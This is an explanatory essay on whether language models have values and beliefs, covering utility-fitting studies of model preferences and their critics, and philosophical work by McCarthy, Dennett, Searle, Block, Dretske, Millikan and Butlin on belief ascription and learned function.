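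They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, which had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible:

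probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the function that turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fit well only if the model's choices are reasonably consistent. No utilities can fit a strict cycle, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that had not been used to fit them, more accurately for larger models. As with AlphaZero's piece values, a short list of numbers summarises many choices.

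Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that value systems have emerged in these models and guide their decisions. Part of their evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This result is meaningful because the utilities came from a different kind of question, but it leaves a large minority of answers unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, named its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time. The researchers also retrained this model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new pairs, but its open-ended answers named its highest-utility option only 30.0% of the time.

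The most widely discussed results were the "exchange rates". For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of lives:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

In a calculation comparing the utility of lives in different countries, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

This is a trade-off rate, but it is a poorer measure of the strength of a preference than it seems. If a is the same for both countries, the rate depends on the difference in b divided by a. A model with a difference of 2.3 and an a of 1 has a rate of about ten, and so does a model with a difference of 0.23 and an a of 0.1. If the variances add up to 1, the first model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time, and the second only 59% of the time. The second model slightly favors Japanese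 lives, and its choices depend little on how many lives are at stake. That is worrying in its own way, but it doesn't show that the model firmly values one group's lives ten times as much as another's.

### Forced choices and "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the unequal values came partly from forcing the model to choose. When they asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" for every pair.

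They found similar instability in an opinion survey and a simulated hiring task. In the survey, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed five leading models' responses by more than people's responses typically differ between countries. In the hiring task, the models compared cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Asking them to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of the six values tested.

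Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put unrelated software code before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed highly correlated across these changes. This shows that the utilities aren't just noise, but it doesn't resolve Khan's objection, because every version still forced a choice between two options. A high correlation across very different outcomes is also weak evidence that close comparisons are stable. Obvious preferences, such as a free kayak over an asteroid strike, keep the correlation high, so the order of 11 countries could change a good deal without much effect on it.

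However, answering "no preference" doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright, and developers have obvious reasons to train it to do so. Khan and colleagues also used average ratings instead of fitted curves, and they accept that stable preferences may exist in narrow cases. Their result shows that the preference disappears when the model can decline to state one, but it could still matter when the model has to choose.

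When forced to choose, the model might only be breaking ties between lives it otherwise treats as equal. Unequal numbers would help test this. A model that only breaks ties should save five Americans rather than one Japanese person, while a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should save the Japanese person. If the model saved the Japanese person even when it could answer "no preference", the case for unequal values would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if the same pattern appeared in tasks people actually give the model that don't ask it to compare the value of lives, such as drafting a plan to distribute medical aid.

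## Is predictive success enough to justify saying that a machine believes something?

The utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices are useful only if they predict further choices. Some people think beliefs are similar: saying that a machine believes something is a way to predict what it will do, and the description needs no further support if it keeps predicting correctly. Others reply that a description can predict correctly without being true.

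### The thermostat

McCarthy credited a thermostat with three beliefs, one for each condition of the room that it distinguishes. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on. He also held that it doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", because the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language. Saying that the thermostat has one of the three beliefs is shorthand for which state it is in, what put it there and what it will do to the furnace.

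The shorthand saves little effort for a thermostat. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward when people know a machine's structure, but most useful when they know very little of it. One of his examples was a time-sharing system, which divides a large computer among many users. If it refuses to run a user's job, he might guess that it believes he has just had a turn, he has used up his quota, or the job needs something unavailable. Someone who knows very little about the code can often test these guesses one at a time, though they may all be wrong. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

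We might still need to describe a machine as having beliefs even if we knew everything about it. McCarthy imagined robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Such a robot could know all its world's rules and its starting position, but its simulation would run more slowly than the world, so it could never catch up with the present. McCarthy claimed, without a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots.

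McCarthy also wanted to stop people from ascribing whatever beliefs they liked. A good set of ascribed beliefs should be mostly consistent, include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly with new observations, and make the machine's behaviour look like a way of reaching its goals. It should also be as small as possible, so a stone, which does nothing, gets no beliefs. McCarthy compared the task to breaking a cipher, where it is hard to prove that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because its behaviour is simple enough to fit more than one description. McCarthy mentions a second one, with one belief about the actual temperature and another about what the temperature should be, and says it isn't clear which is better.

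### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle wrote in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument. He explained that we find it natural to say an automatic door knows when to open because tools extend our own purposes, but that this doesn't show that the door knows anything. He also thought that a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats, telephones and light switches fails because it can't tell us what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

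McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, denied having meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is worthwhile only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about it, as is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, an adult might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child can then predict what the thermostat will do without knowing how it measures temperature. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. A number system includes both, even though nobody needs it to deal with no things or one thing.

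This deals with the light switches better than with Searle's complaint that thermostats don't have beliefs in the sense that people do. By McCarthy's own standard, a legitimate ascription expresses the same information about the machine as about a person. A woman who believes that her room is too hot may open a window, take off her jumper or ring the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants, whereas a thermostat with that belief will just turn off the furnace. Ascribing the belief to the thermostat therefore expresses some of the same information, but far less of it. Perhaps that only makes the thermostat a limiting case, as the analogy with numbers suggests, since zero is a number even though nobody can divide by it. Or perhaps nothing can have one belief without having many others, in which case the sentence about the candle is a useful fiction. Predictive success can't decide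 between these positions, because the candle will turn off the furnace whichever is right.

McCarthy (1986) later defended his view on more general grounds, writing that everyday mental notions ascribe structure that people infer from behaviour. He wrote that children learn to use these notions without knowing anything about neurons, because the notions explain what others do, and that children also draw analogies with what they observe in themselves. Someone on Searle's side could reply that the difficulty lies in this analogy, because it gets weaker as the machine gets less like us.

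### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of mental language around prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we trace the effects of the input through the circuits. From the *design stance*, we assume that the parts work properly and follow the program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as having goals and information about the board, work out the most reasonable move, and predict that it will make that move. ("Intentional" is the philosophers' term for states that are about something, and doesn't mean "on purpose".) If a player leaves her rook where the computer's bishop can take it without loss, she can predict the capture without having seen the program.

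Predictions from the intentional stance can fail because the machine is broken or because its program is poor. People accept this risk when the other stances are impractical. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that an opponent did best to treat them rather like intelligent humans. The same person could return to the design stance to improve the program and to the physical stance to repair the hardware.

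Dennett's definition of an *intentional system* says only that ascribing beliefs to it works. He therefore thought it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has beliefs, though he did not conclude that it does. A sceptic who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same predictions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a 2009 formulation in which Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. The word "voluminously" matters because we can make a new prediction at every move of a chess computer, but only the same one over and over about a thermostat.

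List applies this account to AI but warns that many people will think it makes agency seem to depend too much on the interpreter. Searle had already objected to AI research on similar grounds. He argued that anyone could treat hurricanes as mental unless the difference between the mental and the nonmental lies in the systems themselves.

### The queen that comes out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recounts that a chess programmer told him a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, no part of the program means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

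Suppose a chess program uses Shannon's piece values and adds a tenth of a pawn for every move its pieces have available. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four possible moves. Moving it to the side of the board gives it thirteen. Moving the king's knight to its usual square instead gives the knight two more moves but takes three away from the queen. A program that looks only a few moves ahead will therefore tend to send out its queen, although the rule about available moves doesn't mention queens and applies at every stage of the game.

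So if the program has this belief, it has it as a whole. The piece values don't favour early moves, and the search picks whatever scores highest. A programmer who wants to cure the habit can't find the belief and delete it. She has to make available moves worth less, or add a penalty, and then watch more games. Someone who found no such belief in any part of the program would not have refuted the remark, and someone who confirmed the remark by playing against it would not have learned anything about a particular part. (Nor would it help to name one of the parts "queen strategy", a practice that the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against in the 1970s.)

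Beliefs can be ascribed to part of a system as well as to the whole. In McCarthy's house, it made sense to suspect an individual thermostat because each had its own readings and its own effect on the heating. The rule about available moves, however, affects play only in combination with the rest of the program.

McCarthy thought that Dennett's 1971 paper credited chess programs with too much. He wrote that the programs' beliefs almost always concern particular positions, and that they believe almost no general propositions about chess. No program of the time could represent the statement that Black has a backward pawn and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by attacking it. McCarthy wasn't discussing the story about the queen, but "queens should come out early" is also a general proposition. A person who held that opinion could defend it, expect other players to share it, and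 give it up after reading a book on openings. The program can do none of this. Ascribing the opinion to it lets us predict its opening moves and little else, which is more than we can predict from the thermostat's beliefs but much less than from a person's.

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment also concerns wholes and parts. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for responding to strings of Chinese characters with other strings. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contains the whole system. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. McCarthy answered by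 distinguishing the man ("Mr Hyde") from the process he carries out ("Dr Jekyll"). He held that the process understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't, if it meets the other conditions for understanding.

The chess program suggests that Searle's inference is risky, because the program tends to favour queens although the processor running it does not. This weakens an argument against the system's understanding Chinese, but gives no reason to think that it does understand.

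### A table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed a sensible reply for everything the other person might have typed, and the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. Block said that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though someone talking to it could ascribe beliefs to it and predict its answers as well as she could predict a friend's.

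Nobody could build this machine. If the other person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, 30 turns would require 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the claim that behaviour settles the matter by definition. Smaller tables do exist, such as a printed card that lists the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses. A player who keeps failing to beat the card might naturally say that it saw her threat and blocked it, though she would be less likely to say so once she had read it.

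Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) defends talk of beliefs against the charge that they exist only in the observer's interpretation. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, if a grid of 900 dots forms black and white bands with nine dots the wrong colour, we can describe the bands and list the nine exceptions instead of giving the colour of every dot. Dennett thought beliefs were patterns of this kind in behaviour. In chess, "It wants to win and can see that my rook is undefended" replaces a long list of positions and moves, but introduces some errors. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be nothing to settle which was right. McCarthy, using his cipher analogy, expected such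 cases to be rare.

This is a good answer to the worry about hurricanes, because attributing desires to a hurricane doesn't improve the forecast. It doesn't answer Block, because the conversations in his table contain the same patterns as a person's conversations. If the patterns are enough, the machine has beliefs. A follower of Dennett could accept that conclusion, but anyone who rejects it has to require something about how the behaviour is produced. Even people who care only about prediction have a reason to look inside the machine, since only someone who knows about the table will expect the conversation to break down after an hour.

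### One number for sixteen answers

These arguments leave open how well belief ascriptions predict anything in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the machine learning researcher Bryan Wilder, measures this for nine language models. Each model handled 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, a case was a patient's age, medical history and other details from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the models had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

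For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked how likely the event was on a five-point scale. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve presented four decisions in three ways each. These three framings of one decision are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best expected result:

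- threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- bet: gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not
- costs: missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one

If a language model has a belief about the patient, all 16 answers should reflect it. Smolin and Wilder represent the belief by a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1. They assume that the stated probability varies randomly around z, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision question j depends on z as follows:

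stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

logit Pr(yes to j) = αj + βj × logit(z), with βj > 0

The beta distribution in the first line has a mean of z, and a larger φ makes it narrower. In the second line, logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Because β is positive, a higher z makes "yes" more likely. The two answers are equally likely when logit(z) = −α ÷ β, and the researchers treat that value of z as the decision threshold. A larger β makes the answers switch more sharply around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 2, a language model would recommend screening 16% of the time when z is 0.1 and 75% of the time when z is 0.3. With a β of 0.5, the figures would be 40% and 57%.

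The formulas also assume that the 16 answers are independent of each other once z is known. This is a strong assumption, because one number must then account for everything the answers have in common.

The researchers estimated α, β and φ for each language model and domain. Then, in cases they had set aside, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions.

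For highly capable language models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose chance of answering "yes" rose with z only weakly and with a lot of noise. The most capable models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold. Using two numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

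### Predicting unfamiliar questions

An observer who has already seen how a language model responds to bets might be predicting its habits with bets, not its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore also tested predictions for framings and domains that they had not used to fit the formula. They inserted the threshold τ that each question implies, such as 0.2 for the three framings above, and used the same α and β for every framing:

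logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

They fitted this formula to two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked answers almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions for weaker models were much less accurate than before. This is better evidence for belief than the first set of results, because there is no obvious reason why a summary of how a system talks about kidney patients should also predict its answers about werewolves.

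The researchers also found that a capable language model's stated probability is a good measure of z. For the best models, it alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. It was a much poorer guide for weak models, which also tended to treat equivalent framings differently. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs. In their view, one underlying state can guide all the answers without being on a probability scale, and people also give inconsistent answers when they put numbers on what they think.

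It is less clear which system has the belief. The researchers had two language models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Roughly half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer could usually predict decisions to some extent from answers that followed a different piece of reasoning, but generally predicted them better from answers that followed the same piece. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so "DeepSeek believes that this patient is ill" may be true of one conversation and false of another.

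### Whole systems and components

The tests cover only single decisions about unknowns with two possible values. Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still need to find out whether beliefs predict behaviour in other kinds of task. They claim only that ascribing beliefs to language models is useful for prediction, and they warn against assuming that the models form or revise beliefs as humans do.

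Much simpler systems could pass the same tests. Suppose the lender fits a model that gives each applicant a probability of default, and adds a few lines of code to report this number, compare it with any threshold and work out which bets to accept. That number would perfectly predict all the program's answers about the applicant, however the questions were framed. On McCarthy's view, the program can be said to have very limited beliefs about applicants. Anyone who finds that absurd should also deny that coherent answers are enough to show that a language model has beliefs.

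Block's objection applies too. Sixteen questions about 500 cases in each of three domains produce 24,000 answers. A program that looked up the recorded answers of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest systems in the study, would get the same scores, even in the transfer tests. But it couldn't answer questions about a new patient, as GPT-5.6 Terra could. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it comes from knowing how each produces its answers, since their scores are the same.

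Still, the ascriptions could have failed, and for the weaker language models they largely did. The study therefore gives good support for saying that a highly capable language model, as a whole, "thinks this patient is probably ill" in tasks like these.

It provides no evidence about components, because z is a number in the researchers' formula, which they estimated from the answers without examining any activations. The same answers could come from one state in the language model that works like z, from several states that together have this effect, or from many computations that are not about the patient's risk, as the chess program's habit came from a rule about available moves.

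The same is true of products that include a language model. Suppose a clinic adds a hand-written rule that recommends screening for every patient with diabetes. A z inferred from the product's recommendations would describe the language model and the rule together. To find out what the language model contributes, the clinic could switch off the rule and ask the questions again. To attribute the belief to a state inside the language model, it would have to find that state and test what it does.

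## Does it matter whether a component was built or learned?

A design claim depends on whether a person picked the −6 or a program fitted it, but an effect claim does not. Philosophers have offered two reasons why an attitude claim might also depend on a component's origin. Some argue that a state can mean something to a system only if the system learned to use it, which favours learned components. Others argue that a belief has to be a separate state with its own effects, which favours engineered components because a trained network tends to spread what it has learned over many weights.

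### Meaning that comes from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning matters. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains that Dretske began with *indication*, a reliable dependence of one thing on another, as when smoke indicates fire. Indication can't be mistaken, because the first thing occurs only if the second does. Since representations can be mistaken, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

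The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature only because a designer gave it that function, so its content is derived. Dretske contrasted such devices with animals that learn. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first it has no connection with bar-pressing. Because the state indicates the light, training makes it a cause of bar-pressing. Indicating the light is now the state's function, though no designer assigned it. For Dretske, the state is then a belief, or at least a primitive forerunner of one.

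Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks Dretske's account into three conditions:

- Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in such a state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A thermostat meets only the first condition. Its strip controls the furnace because an engineer knew that the strip bends with the temperature, so the engineer's knowledge explains the connection.

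The loan score shows that the difference is real. Suppose an employee swaps two columns in the lender's records, so that the one labelled "late payments" holds years at address and the other holds late payments. The hand-written formula depends on its author's understanding of the labels, so the applicant with one late payment and eight years at an address now scores 40 − 6 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = −7.5 instead of 38. If a program fits a formula to the swapped records, that formula depends on what the columns actually tracked. It will give a weight of 0.5 to the column labelled "late payments" and −6 to the other, and the applicant will still score 38.

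So the fitted scorecard seems to meet all three conditions, and on Dretske's account it would have something like a belief about late payments. Many people will find that too generous. Butlin raises a similar objection about AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activations in AlexNet may be correlated with pictures of pandas and make the network answer "panda", and training will have preserved that connection because of the correlation. AlexNet would then count as an agent on Dretske's account, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal.

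### From functions to goals

Butlin therefore adds a requirement for agency: the learning process must be sensitive to how one output makes later rewards possible. His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

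Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount on future reward.

For example, suppose a player can take one point now or make a detour that earns nothing but leads to a move worth ten points. Taking either the one point or the ten ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. On the first detour, the estimate for the ten-point move rises to 5. On the second, the estimate for starting the detour rises to half of 0.9 × 5, which is 2.25. The estimate for taking the single point can never exceed 1, so the system now rates the detour higher. AlexNet can't learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

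By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text isn't an agent. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to exploit that. Developers train some language models further with rewards for whole answers, as Butlin notes, so two models with similar abilities may differ in whether they have goals in his sense.

He applies the requirement to a system's history rather than its present abilities. If engineers freeze a game-playing system's weights after training, it remains an agent, because what it learned still explains its moves. A second network that learns to copy those moves from labelled examples is not an agent, even if it plays identically.

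This is an account of agency, and Butlin says that he isn't concerned with representation. But it implies that if training preserves a feature because of its effects, then producing those effects is the feature's function. AlexNet's panda pattern can therefore have a function, and can fail to perform it, although AlexNet has no goals. Someone who accepts this can say that the pattern is there to detect pandas without implying that AlexNet has the goal of finding them.

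### Functions that come from selection

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) gave an earlier account of function that doesn't require learning. A heart pumps and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function.

Millikan extended the idea to representation. On her approach, what a signal means depends on the conditions under which past signals led to success. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, including lead pellets that an experimenter tosses at it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it caught food, so the signal from the frog's eye means that there is food, not just a small dark thing, and is false when the frog sees a pellet.

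The frog didn't have to learn this. Dretske doubted that any concepts or beliefs are innate, but Dennett objected that evolution is also a long process of trial and error. If learning can give a state a function during an animal's life, it is hard to see why selection can't do so over the life of a species.

If selection can give a component its function, many hand-built components have the right kind of history too. For example, a hundred lenders might each guess a weight for late payments. Those with bad guesses lose money and abandon their formulas, while new lenders copy the formulas that survive. Years later, lenders use a weight of −6 because it has kept losses down, even though a person typed every copy and no program fitted the weight. Anyone who thinks function depends on selection should therefore ask why a component is still in use, as well as who or what first produced its numbers.

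### The two-bitser

Dennett used a vending machine to argue that a state's history doesn't give it a meaning independent of interpretation. His "two-bitser" (two bits is American slang for a quarter) goes into a state called Q when someone inserts a US quarter. It sometimes also accepts worthless metal discs. Accepting a disc is a mistake only because the people who made and own the machine want it to accept quarters.

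Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine can't tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian soft-drink company picks the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then Q means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and responding to a US quarter with Q is now a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

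Few people would mind saying this about a vending machine, but Dennett controversially claimed that the same is true of us, because natural selection designed our brains much as engineers designed the two-bitser. He thought that when the history of selection supports two interpretations of a state equally well, no further fact determines which is right. Dretske hoped that learning would supply such a fact. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire underived meaning through learning, though it couldn't have any when it was created.

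To see what learning adds, we can replace the two-bitser with a small network that an American firm trains to recognize and accept quarters by their size, weight and material. On Dretske's account, the network makes a mistake whenever it accepts a quarter-balboa. But a Panamanian firm could train a network on quarter-balboas, and because the two coins have the same measurements, it could end up with the same weights. That network would make a mistake whenever it accepted a US quarter. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by inspecting their weights or inserting coins, so the only relevant evidence would be the training records.

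Even complete records may not be enough to determine what a state has the function of indicating. Stich points out that, besides the light, the state in the rat's brain indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. These conditions held together throughout the training, and he sees no way to decide which one the state has the function of indicating.

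He also describes birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look the same but don't store the foul-tasting substance. The bird's internal state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only that the butterfly is one or the other where viceroys are common. If viceroys become gradually rarer across a region, there is no principled place to say that the state starts to indicate monarchs alone, so it is unclear whether a bird in the middle that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake.

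Learned components have this problem whenever two things go together in the training data, as the coin and the right-hand wall did for the agents in CoinRun. A designer can avoid it by writing down that the machine is for US quarters and nothing else. Dretske may consider derived content second-rate, but people often have better evidence of what it is. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

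### Who chose the training?

One might object that a learned component's content is derived after all, because people choose its data and objective. People labeled every image in AlexNet's training set, and the lender decided that its model should predict default.

But designing a lesson is different from assigning a meaning to each state that results from it. Dretske thought that the rat's state had acquired a meaning of its own, even though an experimenter chose the light, the bar and the food. Parents and teachers likewise choose much of what children learn, and the children's beliefs are still their own.

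The rat also differs from the scorecard because food was good for the rat before the experiment began. A low prediction error is good for the lender, but it is hard to see how it could be good for the scorecard. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, required symbols to have "a relevance for the entity manipulating them" before they count as information. Someone who accepts that requirement could agree that the fitted scorecard learned and still deny that late payments mean anything to it.

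Dretske later took a stricter position. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in his earlier book. Butlin also thinks a designer's involvement can give us more reason to say that what a learning process preserves has a function, because engineers build these processes to improve performance.

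The objection therefore seems to refute the claim that people contribute nothing to a learned component's goals, but it is much weaker against the claim that the component's particular states got their roles from what they track.

### A copied weight

Suppose an engineer copies the fitted weights, −6 and 0.5, into a new program. A credit manager who has seen neither program guesses the same two numbers and writes a third program with them. All three programs give every applicant the same score, but only the first program's weights were learned from data.

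If only an original's states, and not a copy's, can have underived meaning, then hardly any language model that people use could have beliefs of its own, even if the one that came out of training did. A company that trains a language model normally runs copies of its weights on many machines, and those copies never went through training.

Those who think history matters can avoid this. The engineer's program has its weights because training produced them, just as an animal has a heart because of what earlier hearts did. Copying can therefore pass on a function. The credit manager's program has no such history, so on this view its weights have only the function she gave them.

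*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests another way for an installed state to qualify. Besides acquiring states that already represent something, a system may have a state that only later comes to represent something. Builders could therefore install states that are bound to become representations later. The credit manager's guess might likewise gain a function of its own once the lender has kept it for years because it works.

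If a state's content depends on a history of selection or learning, programs with identical numbers and outputs can differ in what their states mean. The usual test of whether this is acceptable is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living person formed by chance in a swamp. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, accounts that require such a history seem to imply that none of Swampman's states has content, and critics treat this as a reason to reject them. Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion about agency, that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

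The three programs' histories help in judging whether a program is making a mistake, though they aren't needed to predict its decisions. Suppose the original lender counted a payment as late after 30 days, and the new lender counts it as late after one. The copied −6 then multiplies a different quantity from the one in the training data, so people who know where it came from have grounds to say that the new lender is misusing it. But if the credit manager had one-day delays in mind when she guessed −6, her program is being used as she intended, even if it predicts badly.

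### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

The argument from storage is that hand-built and learned components hold information differently. An engineer can make the scorecard ignore late payments by deleting one term, without affecting the address term, but a neural network usually has no such term to delete.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon thought this threatened the whole idea of belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Suppose Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her assistant, and believes she can do either at the office. When she goes, we think it possible that only her belief about the email made her go, even though she had the other reason too. This makes sense only if one belief can cause an action while another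 doesn't.

They then trained a small network, A, to judge whether 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur" were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained a second network, B, on the same 16 propositions and one more, "fish have eggs".

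They argued that no separate part of network A stores "dogs have fur". Many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each helps encode many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief about dogs, rather than another of its beliefs, caused a particular output. Network B encodes one more proposition than A, but the two differ in weights throughout the network rather than by one extra item. They also claimed that the many possible networks that encode "dogs have fur" share no useful feature that we can describe in terms of units and weights.

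They concluded only that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them. So unless human memory works differently, their argument gives no reason to say that people have beliefs but networks don't.

### Separate beliefs in shared weights

A network with two weights shows where the argument may go wrong. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by its weights, adds the results, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. We code proposition P as (1, 1) and proposition R as (1, −1). With weights of 3 and 1, the totals are 4 for P and 2 for R, so the network outputs "true" for both. With weights of 1 and 3, the totals are 4 and −2, so only the output for R changes.

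Both weights had to change, and neither stores R. But the answer about P depends only on the sum of the weights, and the answer about R depends only on the first weight minus the second. Each proposition therefore has its own quantity, even though the two share all their weights. Networks of this kind that answer "true" to P also share a simple property, a positive sum of weights.

Paul Smolensky argued mathematically in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995) that networks with the same belief can share a property that we miss if we look at their weights one by one.

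In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked a different step, giving a counterexample to the idea that when the weights that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in the same weights must be active too. The two-weight network also illustrates their point. When we enter P, both weights contribute to the total, but changing the quantity that decides R without changing that total has no effect on the answer. The network is therefore using the information about P but not the information about R, which is the distinction that common sense draws for Alice.

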